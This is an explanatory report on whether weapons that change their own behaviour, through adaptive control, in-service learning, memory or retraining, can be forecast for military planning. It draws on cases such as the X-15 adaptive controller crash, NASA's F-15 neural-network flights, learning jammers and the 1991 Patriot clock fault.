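# How predictable are weapons that change their own behaviour, for military planning?

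## What is a weapon that changes its own behaviour, and what does "predictable" mean?

Some weapons carry software that can change how they behave after a military has fielded them. The software may adjust a few numbers in flight, keep learning from its sensors over weeks of use, store a memory of earlier missions or, in the most extreme case, write new code for itself. *Self-modification* means any change that a system makes to its own parameters, memory, code or methods. Other weapons change only when people replace something in them. The difference matters to military planners because they must forecast what a weapon will hit and how much harm it will do. They base those forecasts on earlier tests, and a self-modifying weapon may have changed since it was tested.

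Public debate mostly calls these weapons "AI" or "autonomous weapons", but both labels are too broad for this report. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the type they mean. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that neither policymakers nor machine-learning researchers have properly distinguished older autonomous weapons from those that run on modern AI.

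Much of this software is a trained model, a formula that turns input numbers, such as sensor readings, into output numbers, such as a score for how closely an object resembles a missile. Its parameters are the numbers inside the formula that set how much each input counts. For example, a made-up recogniser with two parameters multiplies an object's speed by 2 and its heat by 1, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 6. An object with speed 3 and heat 1 scores 7 and sets off the alarm. If the first parameter changes from 2 to 1.5, the same object scores 5.5 and does not set off the alarm, even though the rest of the software is unchanged.

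Training is the search for good parameters. In the most common form, developers feed the model examples, compare its outputs with the right answers, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Modern image recognisers have millions of parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from them what the model will do with a new picture. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, contrasts machine learning with older, rule-based software, in which programmers write down in advance how inputs lead to outputs. A machine-learning system derives this relationship from data, so its developer does not fully know what it has learned.

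### A ladder of change

These weapons can be roughly ranked by how much say people have over each change. At the bottom is the *locked system*, whose software and learned parameters stay fixed until people replace them. Many air defence systems work this way. As the ICRC describes them, sensors detect an incoming object, and the weapon fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. A locked system may contain a trained model, provided that training stopped before release. Its performance can still *drift*, or change gradually, as its surroundings change. For example, if an enemy switches to drones that fly below the speed threshold, the weapon will not fire at them, even though nobody has altered the threshold.

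A *conventional upgrade* is a change that people design, test and release as a numbered version. It can greatly alter a weapon's behaviour. The ICRC points out that a software upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone whose operator picks every target, into one that picks targets itself. Still, the upgrade has a release date and should have a test record.

In a *retraining loop*, developers use data from the field to retrain the model, then release a new locked version. Suppose attack drones keep mistaking wooden decoys for artillery. Crews send back the footage, developers label it, and next week's drones fly with new parameters. Wood and colleagues mention as an attraction of software that supports commanders' decisions that militaries could retrain it as needed when conditions shift. The fleet may behave differently from one week to the next, even though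 no individual drone learns.

At the next level, the weapon makes the change itself, but only by adjusting a few parameters within fixed limits. Adaptive flight controllers, for example, typically adjust their gains, the numbers that set how strongly the fins respond to an error in course. Wise and Lavretsky (2014), engineers at Boeing, report that Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) kits, which turn unguided bombs into guided ones, began using adaptive control algorithms with the 500-pound version. Each bomb flies only once, so its adjustments don't carry over to the next bomb.

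With *in-service learning*, which engineers also call online or in situ learning, a weapon keeps learning after fielding and retains what it learns. Its behaviour changes without any human decision to release the change. For example, a gun turret might use its misses to work out how far ahead of a moving target to aim, and keep the correction for later engagements. After a month, two turrets that left the factory identical may shoot differently because they have met different targets. Civilian developers have mostly avoided in-service learning. According to the ICRC, most of them in 2019 finished training before release, because mixing training with use led to more errors and failures. As a warning, the ICRC cites a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning in public and soon began expressing extremist views.

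A system with memory can change its behaviour without any change to its parameters. A reusable strike drone might keep a list of radar sites that turned out to be decoys and consult it on every flight. The model stays the same, but its input now includes the list, so a signal that led to an attack in March may not lead to one in June. Comparing the drone's parameters with those of the tested version would not reveal the change.

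At the highest level, the system rewrites its own code or methods. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a drone swarm whose planning software writes and installs a different search routine after losing several aircraft to a new jammer. The nearest existing technology is agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing, often including writing programs. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) considers generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because they introduce uncontrolled non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Non-determinism is a separate problem from self-modification, since a locked language model can also vary its answers, and a system that rewrites its own code might do so repeatably.

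A change's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A numbered upgrade that lets the machine select targets changes far more than a bomb's adjustment of its gains. Lawyers also classify changes differently. They ask whether a weapon has only optimised how it pursues a fixed goal or has become a modified weapon that needs a new *weapon review*, the state's legal check that it can use the weapon lawfully.

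### Learning is not autonomy

A weapon can learn without choosing its own targets, and the reverse is also true. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not use AI. A landmine meets the definition, although its behaviour is about as fixed as a weapon's can be. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the definition the ICRC used at the time. The ICRC adds that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rules.

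With the guided bomb, by contrast, people choose the point it should hit, and the controller adapts only how the bomb gets there. Another example comes from a crewed test aircraft rather than a weapon in use. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes how NASA let a neural network (a kind of trained model) learn in real time aboard an F-15 in 2006. The network altered the aircraft's control gains while engineers fed simulated failures into the controls, with a pilot in the cockpit throughout.

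Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describe the distinction as one between autonomy and intelligence. Autonomy is a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence is its ability to work out the best way of achieving them. They write that machines gain autonomy because people decide to grant it, not as a result of growing more intelligent. This seems right about permission to attack, but it offers limited reassurance, because a gunner who pulls the trigger of the learning turret still relies on an aim correction that nobody has tested.

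Autonomy and learning also create different uncertainties for a planner. The planner does not know which target will trigger an autonomous weapon, or when and where, while learning makes it uncertain whether a weapon still responds to a given target as it did in tests. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC worries most about weapons that combine the two, where machine learning changes how the weapon functions after an attack has begun, so that it applies force in circumstances the user did not foresee.

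### What "predictable" means

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), starts from the premise that an AI system should do what people expect of it (predictability) and for reasons they can understand (*understandability*). It then examines how much of each a particular use of a weapon requires and how anyone could assure it, which suggests that no single threshold will fit every case.

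Spazian and colleagues, summarising the study's findings a year later, say that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. A manufacturer therefore can't print a missile's predictability on a data sheet as it can the missile's weight. The same missile may rarely surprise a crew that has trained with it for years over open sea, but often surprise a new crew using it over a city. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a short summary of the study, lists standard metrics for grading both qualities among its recommendations, which implies that planners had no standard score to look up.

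Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. They add that correct outcomes can be unpredictable as well as incorrect ones, so a system can surprise its users even when it works as designed.

This is one reason to distinguish predictability from reliability, which the ICRC treats as a measure of how often a system fails. An anti-personnel mine may reliably detonate whenever enough weight presses on it, yet nobody can say who will step on it or when. A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable. If one rocket in five fails to ignite, a planner who knows the rate can fire more of them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends judging reliability in context, by asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user.

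Understandability is also different from predictability. Anyone can understand how a mine works, but that does not help to forecast who its victim will be. A recogniser that no engineer can explain may still have produced results steady enough over thousands of trials for people to forecast the next one fairly well, if neither the conditions nor the model changes.

### Actions and effects

The most important distinction for planning is between predicting a weapon's actions and predicting their effects. *Action predictability* is how well one can forecast what the system will do, step by step. *Effect predictability* is how well one can forecast the results of its use, including what it hits, where, when and with what harm.

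Suppose a guided bomb with an adaptive controller leaves the aircraft with one fin slightly bent. The controller commands a small deflection to correct the course, but the bomb turns less than it should. The controller detects this, raises its gains and commands a larger deflection, perhaps also moving the opposite fin to stop a roll. An engineer who had forecast the fin movements from the design would be wrong for most of the fall, but the bomb still lands where the planner expected. A controller with fixed gains might have moved the fins as forecast and missed. In this case the adaptation gives up some action predictability to protect effect predictability. The bent fin is an invented example, but NASA has tested the same principle in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes flights in which a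 learning controller had to control the aircraft with a simulated frozen stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail.

Anti-radar loitering weapons, which circle over an area and dive on radars they detect, show the opposite pattern. The ICRC notes that such a weapon may attack only when it picks up one specific type of signal, so its actions follow a known rule. The user still does not know which radar it will strike, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. The ICRC makes nearly the same division, calling knowledge of the process "narrow" predictability and knowledge of the outcome "broad" predictability.

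Planners care mostly about a weapon's effects, but its route can matter too. The ICRC compares one kind of machine learning to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. The drop will surely end up in the lake below, but nobody can say by what path or when. A weapon's effect depends on when it arrives and, if it falls short, on what lies under its path.

### Working with an envelope

Exact forecasts are rare in war, even with simple weapons. A gunner knows how widely shells scatter, but not where the next one will land. Planners can often use a *behavioural envelope* instead, which is the set of behaviours that a system can be shown to stay within, even if nobody knows in advance exactly what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a similar approach to AI in general. It proposes anticipating indicators such as performance and safety, and argues that being able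 to anticipate them should take priority over performance itself.

A loitering weapon might be able to search only a square of 4 by 4 kilometres, for 30 minutes, and attack only one type of radar. Its search path may be impossible to forecast, but a planner can still examine the square, check whether any such radar stands beside houses, and keep friendly aircraft away for half an hour. The plan still works if the weapon learns a better search pattern, but the planner can't rely on it if the weapon can learn to treat other signals as the radar's or to search outside the square. The planner therefore needs to know which parts of the weapon's behaviour learning can change, but may not need to know what the weapon has learned.

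Some of the limits are physical, since learning cannot add fuel or explosive. The others have to be built into software, for instance through a *run-time monitor*, a simple, separately verified component that watches a complex one and overrides it at a set boundary. *Principles into Practice* likewise tells developers to keep adaptive responses within the bounds of acceptable and intended behaviour. As the ICRC reads it, the law also favours such limits, because commanders must assess every strike that an autonomous weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its activity, and they can do so only under strict constraints.

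If there is a school inside the square, a planner using an envelope must treat it as exposed for the full half hour, however small the real chance of a strike, or else put a probability on that chance. For complex swarms and learning weapons, the ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects from probability distributions tied to the inputs that people anticipate. The objection is stronger when applied to the anticipated inputs than to probability itself, since rejecting probability would also rule out the ordinary artillery shell. UNIDIR has warned that autonomous systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing, and there is further reason to doubt the test figures if the weapon has changed itself since.

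Militaries use those figures in three routine tasks. One is *weaponeering*, which means choosing the type and number of weapons needed for a stated probability of a stated level of damage. If one bomb has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a bridge span, and each bomb succeeds or fails independently, two bombs have an 84 per cent chance and three have about 94 per cent. A planner who must reach 90 per cent therefore sends three.

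A *collateral damage estimate* is a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Analysts base it on what is near the aim point, how far the weapon may miss, and how far its blast and fragments travel.

*Battle damage assessment* means judging, after a strike, what the weapon damaged and whether to strike again. Assessors often have only partial evidence, such as a hole in a roof seen from above, and infer the rest from how that weapon normally behaves.

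## Which weapons learn in service today?

No fielded weapon appears to have been publicly documented changing how it selects targets during a mission without a person releasing the change. Some fielded weapons, such as JDAM bombs with adaptive controllers, do adjust how they steer. Jammers that learn have reached flight tests. People still make most other changes by updating the software between missions. The fullest records of machines that changed themselves come from two crewed research aircraft, the X-15 and a modified F-15, so the detailed evidence concerns flight control more than weapons.

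| System | What changes | When | Who releases the change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDAM, 500-pound version | Controller gains | During the bomb's fall | Nobody; engineers set the method in advance | Fielded weapon |
| X-15 with MH-96 controller | Controller gains | Throughout the flight | Nobody; engineers set the method in advance | Research aircraft, 1961–67 |
| NASA's F-15 | Neural-network weights | During the flight | Nobody, though a control room cleared the network to start | Research aircraft, 2006 |
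| BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures | Jamming signals | During the mission, by design | Nobody, by design | Research programmes |
| Angry Kitten jammer | Jamming techniques | Between missions | Government programmers | On its way to combat use in 2026 |
| X-62A | AI pilots and flight software | Between flights | The test team | Test aircraft |
| Drones with retrained recognisers | Model parameters | Between versions | Developers | In wartime use |
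| Agent Network | Stored memory, if its agents keep any | During use | Nobody, for changes in memory | Launched June 2026 |

### Gains that change in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet for flights of around 12 minutes. On a high flight it went from dense air, where a small movement of the tail turned it sharply, to near-vacuum, where moving the tail had almost no effect. Engineers wanted a controller that could change its own settings in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the result, the MH-96, which flew 65 times on one of the three X-15s.

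When the pilot moved the stick, a simple formula converted the movement into a target rate of rotation. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the target and multiplied the difference by a gain to set how far the tail moved. In an invented example, if the pilot asks for 5 degrees per second and the aircraft is turning at 3, a gain of 0.5 moves the tail by 1 degree. In thin air, 1 degree turns the aircraft too little, so the gain has to rise. In dense air, a high gain turns the aircraft too far. The error then changes sign, the tail swings too far the other way, and the aircraft starts to shake.

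The MH-96 used the first signs of this shaking to set its gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule. The controller filtered its own output to keep only the frequencies at which shaking would show up, took the size of what was left, and subtracted a fixed threshold:

y = |filtered output| − threshold

The controller lowered the gain when y was above zero and raised it when y was below zero. In principle, this held the gain just short of instability at any height and speed, without the controller having to measure either.

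In practice, turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements often pushed the gain too low. During re-entry it could stay too high, because slack in the mechanical linkages delayed the shaking that should have lowered it. Pilots usually didn't notice either error, and NASA judged the aircraft superior to the fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

Large commands caused more serious trouble. They could drive the electronics to their limits, and a signal stuck at its limit no longer carried the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer relied on. The gain changer detected no oscillation and raised the gain further. The tail then began to oscillate more and more widely until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, and the oscillation sustained itself. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch control took all the available movement,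 none was left for roll. On two flights the pilot briefly lost roll control this way.

It also happened on the MH-96's last flight, on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. At 10:34:01 the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft was breaking up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

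Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, a photo caption, cites a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues agree that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the causes further back. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment that arced. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape, when aborting the mission would very likely have made the flight recoverable. Adams, under an extremely high workload, did not disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The longer account is more convincing because it explains why the aircraft was in a spin.

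Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. They could predict the type of failure, but not which flight a faulty experiment and an overloaded pilot would cause it on.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by cutting the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80 per cent. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller, built on mathematical proofs of stability, completed the same simulated flight. Their conclusion that today's methods would have brought every X-15 flight home safely is too strong, because the 80 per cent loss was their own stand-in for the electrical fault, and a proof covers only the kinds of failure that its assumptions describe.

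In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. It is hard to judge from this how safe such vehicles are without knowing how many have flown.

Four decades after the X-15, NASA let software change much more than a few gains. In the F-15 flights of 2006, three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to the ordinary flight controller's commands. Eighty times a second, the software compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot had asked for and adjusted the networks' parameters, or weights, to reduce the error. It ignored errors below a set size, a range called the dead zone, so that the networks would not keep adapting to trivial ones.

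In a test reported by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, two pilots flew in formation with one side of the tail frozen, either at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Without the networks, the three failures should have felt nearly identical once the aircraft had settled. With the networks on, one pilot rated precise sideways control at 7 for the two smaller failures and 4 for the largest, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In the two cases he rated 7, his corrections set off a rolling oscillation. The other pilot gave generally better ratings, and with the 2-degree failure he felt the aircraft flew much like an undamaged one.

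The engineers traced the oscillation to a single weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A second weight had offset the first with the largest failure, but had not grown enough to do so with the smaller ones, because the roll errors fell inside the dead zone and the software never acted on them. When the engineers raised the second weight in a computer model of the 2-degree case, the normal roll response returned. To hold formation, the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which may also have altered how the weights adjusted. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the adaptive system's behaviour "was not always consistent".

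NASA controlled when the networks could learn, but not what they learned. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, switching on a network and a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared each selection beforehand. A limiter let the networks' commands change slowly but restrained fast changes, and disconnected the research controller if the commands crossed an outer boundary. The team also chose manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 70 per cent of what the airframe was designed to bear. Loads on the ailerons, the roll surfaces on the wings, still reached 84 per cent a few times. That left plenty of margin, but the loads exceeded the forecast even though engineers had planned the flights manoeuvre by manoeuvre.

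### Jammers that learn

Electronic warfare means using radio signals to find, deceive or block an enemy's radars and radios. The case for in-service learning is stronger here than in bomb guidance, because an enemy can give a modern radar a new signal by changing its software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains that an aircraft's jammer normally has to identify a radar before it can select a preprogrammed countermeasure. If the radar is unfamiliar, the jammer may have no suitable countermeasure.

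DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme set out to build jammers that could devise countermeasures to unfamiliar radars during a mission, without a person approving each new signal. The software would isolate the unknown radar's signal from the others in the air, assess the threat the radar posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and then measure how the radar reacted. For example, if it sent false echoes and the radar kept tracking the aircraft, it might try a different pattern.

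A sister programme, described in DARPA's *BLADE*, aimed to do the same against radios and to provide battle damage assessment by observing changes in the enemy's transmissions. This assessment is difficult because a radio may fall silent either because the jamming worked or because its operator switched it off and moved. A jammer that learned from the wrong explanation would use a technique more often even though it had achieved nothing.

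The evidence that these systems worked comes mainly from the companies that built them. Lockheed Martin (2016) reported that BLADE had learned to counter adaptive communications in "minutes, not months" during airborne tests. In Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, BAE Systems' manager for the radar programme said that his team had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. These statements are evidence that the software could adapt under test, but they do not include how often it chose a bad countermeasure, which a planner would need to know. DARPA lists BLADE as complete, and neither company's statement shows that a learning version entered service.

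The US Air Force is still developing what it calls cognitive electronic warfare. HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*, a budget summary, lists a new programme to analyse how adversaries use the radio spectrum and to make decisions in real time with the help of machine learning. The $44.3 million requested for fiscal year 2026 is for system development and demonstration, which comes before fielding. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* also describes aircraft that reprogram themselves in flight as a goal for the Air Force, and forecasts that the existing organisation for updating threat data will keep important roles as the Air Force works towards it.

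Colonel Larry Fenner commands the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which updates the Air Force's electronic warfare systems. He is more blunt about cognitive electronic warfare in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*: "I just don't see that we're there yet". He was talking mainly about using AI to replace slow manual work in reprogramming, which is easier than making a jammer that learns by itself in combat. His remark carries more weight than the makers' claims because his wing would probably use the technology.

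Meanwhile, people have become much faster at making the changes themselves. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that Fenner's wing now tests and deploys new waveforms (the signal patterns its equipment transmits) faster than before.

Angry Kitten shows how short such an update cycle can be. Engineers built this jamming pod to imitate enemy jammers in training, and the US military is now turning it against real air defences. DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026), a story from the US military's media service, reports that government programmers can update the pod's response to a new radar tactic in days, while a change through the contractor would take months. That figure comes from people with an interest in the pod's success. Programmers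 write each new technique and the pod carries it out, so this is a fast conventional upgrade. Such fast updates weaken the case for letting a jammer learn on its own, at least against enemies who change their radars from week to week rather than during a flight.

Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a recent flight test by two American companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, that came closer to independent action. According to the companies, one's software supplied data on electronic threats, and the other's used it to redirect drones around them in real time, without human intervention. A locked system can be autonomous in this way. The report does not indicate that the drones altered their own software or responded differently to the same threat afterwards.

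### New software between flights

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, with human safety pilots aboard. In April 2024 DARPA said that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

Machine learning had produced the AI pilots, but engineers on the ground made the changes to the X-62A. On the ladder of change, this is a retraining loop combined with ordinary software upgrades, done very quickly. The aircraft changed greatly between the first and last flights, but the team knew which version it had loaded for each one. The work has since spread to other aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an AI agent has begun to control another modified F-16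 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

Combat drones are updated in a similar loop, with much less documentation. Ukrainian developers train target-recognition software on footage from the front. In December 2024 Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. With that much footage, developers can train a model on the same kind of vehicle under snow, netting or smoke, and add new examples when the enemy changes its camouflage.

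The data are therefore easier to establish than the rest of the cycle. There is little public evidence, especially for the Russian side, about how many days pass between new footage and a new model in 2025 and 2026, or about who approves the release. Short cycles are plausible because the recognisers are small and crews can load software in the field. Even with a very short cycle, each drone's model would stay locked during flight, provided developers train it elsewhere and crews install it before launch. A planner would then need to know which version each unit was flying.

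### Agents that keep a memory

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of why militaries need better ways to test such software. Agent Network is not itself a weapon, since it does not apply force, but it could affect which targets a commander considers and in what order.

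Richard and colleagues describe an agent as an AI model together with its memory, its tools and a program that runs it step by step. The memory may be as simple as a text file that the agent adds to as it works. Like the reusable drone's list of decoys, this memory can change what the agent does without retraining, and a mistaken entry will affect later results too.

This is why Richard and colleagues say that an agent which retains state, meaning information carried over from earlier work, is not the same test article from one week to the next. They are writing about agents in general. They describe Agent Network's purpose and the department's promise of rigorous testing, but they don't establish that its agents keep memories between tasks. If the agents do, Agent Network would be a military system that changes in service without a declared update, though a human decision would still come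 between its output and a strike.

### Target selection in fielded weapons

The adaptive JDAM is therefore the clearest public example of a fielded weapon that modifies itself, but it changes only how it steers towards a point that people have chosen. The evidence suggests that weapons in service do not change how they select targets. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a survey for the US Defense Department, conventional American weapons are mostly automated systems that follow preprogrammed rules, and human operators still limit what armed drones can do automatically. The survey is four years old and concentrates on the United States, so it does not establish what other countries have fielded since.

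Secrecy also makes the lack of a public case weaker evidence that no weapon learns in service. Outsiders may be able to find out what software a guided bomb or attack drone carried by examining its wreckage. A jammer leaves no wreckage when it works, and a military using one that learns during operations would have good reason to hide it, because an enemy who knew how it learned could feed it misleading signals. If militaries have already used weapons that learn in combat without announcing it, they have most likely done so in electronic warfare.

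## Why is learning harder to forecast than an upgrade?

An upgrade changes a whole fleet in one step that people decide beforehand, whereas learning changes each weapon separately, in many small steps that depend on what the weapon has encountered. This makes learning harder to forecast, but upgraded and unchanged weapons can also be unreliable. A clock fault in software that people had written and tested contributed to 28 deaths in 1991, and one type of guided artillery shell lost most of its accuracy in Ukraine within months, although the shell itself had not changed.

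### How people upgrade a weapon

Suppose an air defence missile fires only at objects flying faster than 150 kilometres per hour. The enemy begins to send drones that fly at 120. Crews complain, and the military writes a requirement that the missile engage anything faster than 100. Programmers lower the speed threshold and, because light aircraft also fly at that speed, add a check on the object's size. They then run a regression test, repeating the old tests to see whether the change has broken anything. Perhaps the size check delays the response to fast jets by half a second, and the programmers have to fix the delay.

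The corrected software gets a version number, say 4.2, and release notes that list what changed and which faults remain. Crews train on it, and technicians install it on every launcher. A planner can check which launchers run 4.2 and base a forecast on that version's tests. Two launchers with the same version should respond alike to the same object in the same conditions.

Upgrading can be very slow. Patt (2024) told the US Congress in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* that planning, testing and delivering a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years. Hardware upgrades take time too. According to Army Times' *US, allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections*, the US Army bought 376 anti-jamming kits for its HIMARS rocket launchers over two years and planned to buy 284 more, for HIMARS and an older launcher, between 2025 and 2029. Protected and unprotected launchers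 may serve side by side for years during such a programme, but the army can look up which ones have a kit.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot air defence system to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, it stayed in one place for days and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the congressional audit office, explains why one battery missed a Scud completely.

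After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so each tick lost roughly a ten-millionth of a second. After one hour the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds, which moved the range gate by about 7 metres. After 100 hours the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, which moved the gate by 687 metres.

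On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At 50 per cent the system would no longer track a Scud. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so the limit was about 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this from the data. They assumed that nobody kept a Patriot running that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours.

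On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery failed to track the missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Delivery had taken ten days from its release because the Army needed time to arrange transport. Restarting the computer every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

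Several steps of the upgrade process failed here. The original requirement did not allow for days of continuous use, the warning left out the one figure crews needed, and installation came too late. American commanders had also refused to attach data recorders, fearing these might shut the system down, so the evidence came from Israel. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, shutting the system down for an hour or two each time, but haste alone does not explain the failure, because the fault was much older than the war.

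The fault was nevertheless easy to forecast once somebody had found it, because the shift depended only on the hours since the last restart and followed the same formula in every battery. A learning weapon is harder to forecast because its behaviour can depend on every input it has received since it left the factory.

### One step of learning

Another invented weapon attacks any object that its recogniser scores above a threshold of 0.80. Its sensors observe a vehicle, the recogniser scores it at 0.86, and the weapon attacks. It then receives a report that the attack succeeded. This report is the feedback signal, the information a learning system uses to evaluate its own behaviour. A rule in the software lowers the threshold by 0.01 after each reported success and raises it by 0.02 after each reported failure, so the threshold falls to 0.79. The weapon will now attack an object scored at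 0.795, which it would not have attacked before.

Within a single mission, the weapon has made an observation, received feedback, changed a parameter and begun to behave differently. Nobody wrote a requirement for this change, tested it or told the crew. When only one threshold changes, an engineer can at least state exactly what is different. A neural network would change thousands or millions of parameters in the same step, and the engineer could not list the objects it would now treat differently.

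The threshold after any number of attacks is

threshold = 0.80 − 0.01 × successes + 0.02 × failures

Suppose two of these weapons, A and B, leave the factory identical. A reports 20 successes, which lowers its threshold to 0.60. B reports 10 successes and 10 failures, which raises its threshold to 0.90. If both then detect an object scored at 0.70, A attacks it and B does not. Neither has malfunctioned. Even though the designers know the learning rule perfectly, they cannot predict whether a weapon will attack this object unless they know which weapon it is and what successes and failures it has reported.

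A and B could have ended up with different thresholds even in identical surroundings. Suppose every attack by every weapon in the fleet has a two-in-three chance of success, whatever the threshold. The average threshold then stays at 0.80, because two small steps down cancel one larger step up, but individual thresholds still spread out by chance. After 20 attacks each, about one weapon in three will have a threshold of 0.72 or lower, or of 0.87 or higher. About 6 in 100 will attack the object scored at 0.70, which none of them would have attacked on the first day.

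The order of B's successes and failures can also matter. If the ten failures come last, its threshold falls to 0.70 and then climbs to 0.90. If they come first, the threshold reaches 1.00 after the tenth. No score can exceed 1.00, so the weapon never attacks again and never gets the ten successes that would have brought the threshold back down. Even at 0.90, B no longer attacks objects scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so it receives no reports that could show they were good targets.

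A military could stop the fleet from diverging by pooling the reports. A and B together have 30 successes and 10 failures, which gives a shared threshold of 0.70, so both would hold fire on the object scored at exactly 0.70. But A's easy successes would then lower the threshold for B, which may be working in a much harder place, and any bad lesson would reach every weapon at once.

Good records would also help. Anyone who has the counts for A and B can calculate both thresholds, just as anyone who knew a Patriot's running time could calculate its error. A copy of a neural network's current parameters would record the weapon's state exactly, but engineers would still have to test that copy to find out how it responds to new objects.

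### Losing old skills

A threshold can only go up or down, but a trained model has many skills that share the same parameters, so a change that improves one skill may damage another. Engineers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Recent measurements of it come from robots and simulations, not weapons.

In *EqC* (2026), robots that could stack blocks in 96.7 per cent of attempts had to learn to stack cups, which they had never handled. After the first round of additional training, they succeeded with cups 35 per cent of the time, but their success with blocks had fallen to 60 per cent. The experimenters discovered this unintended loss by testing the robots on blocks again. Further training aimed at the weakened skill helped to recover it.

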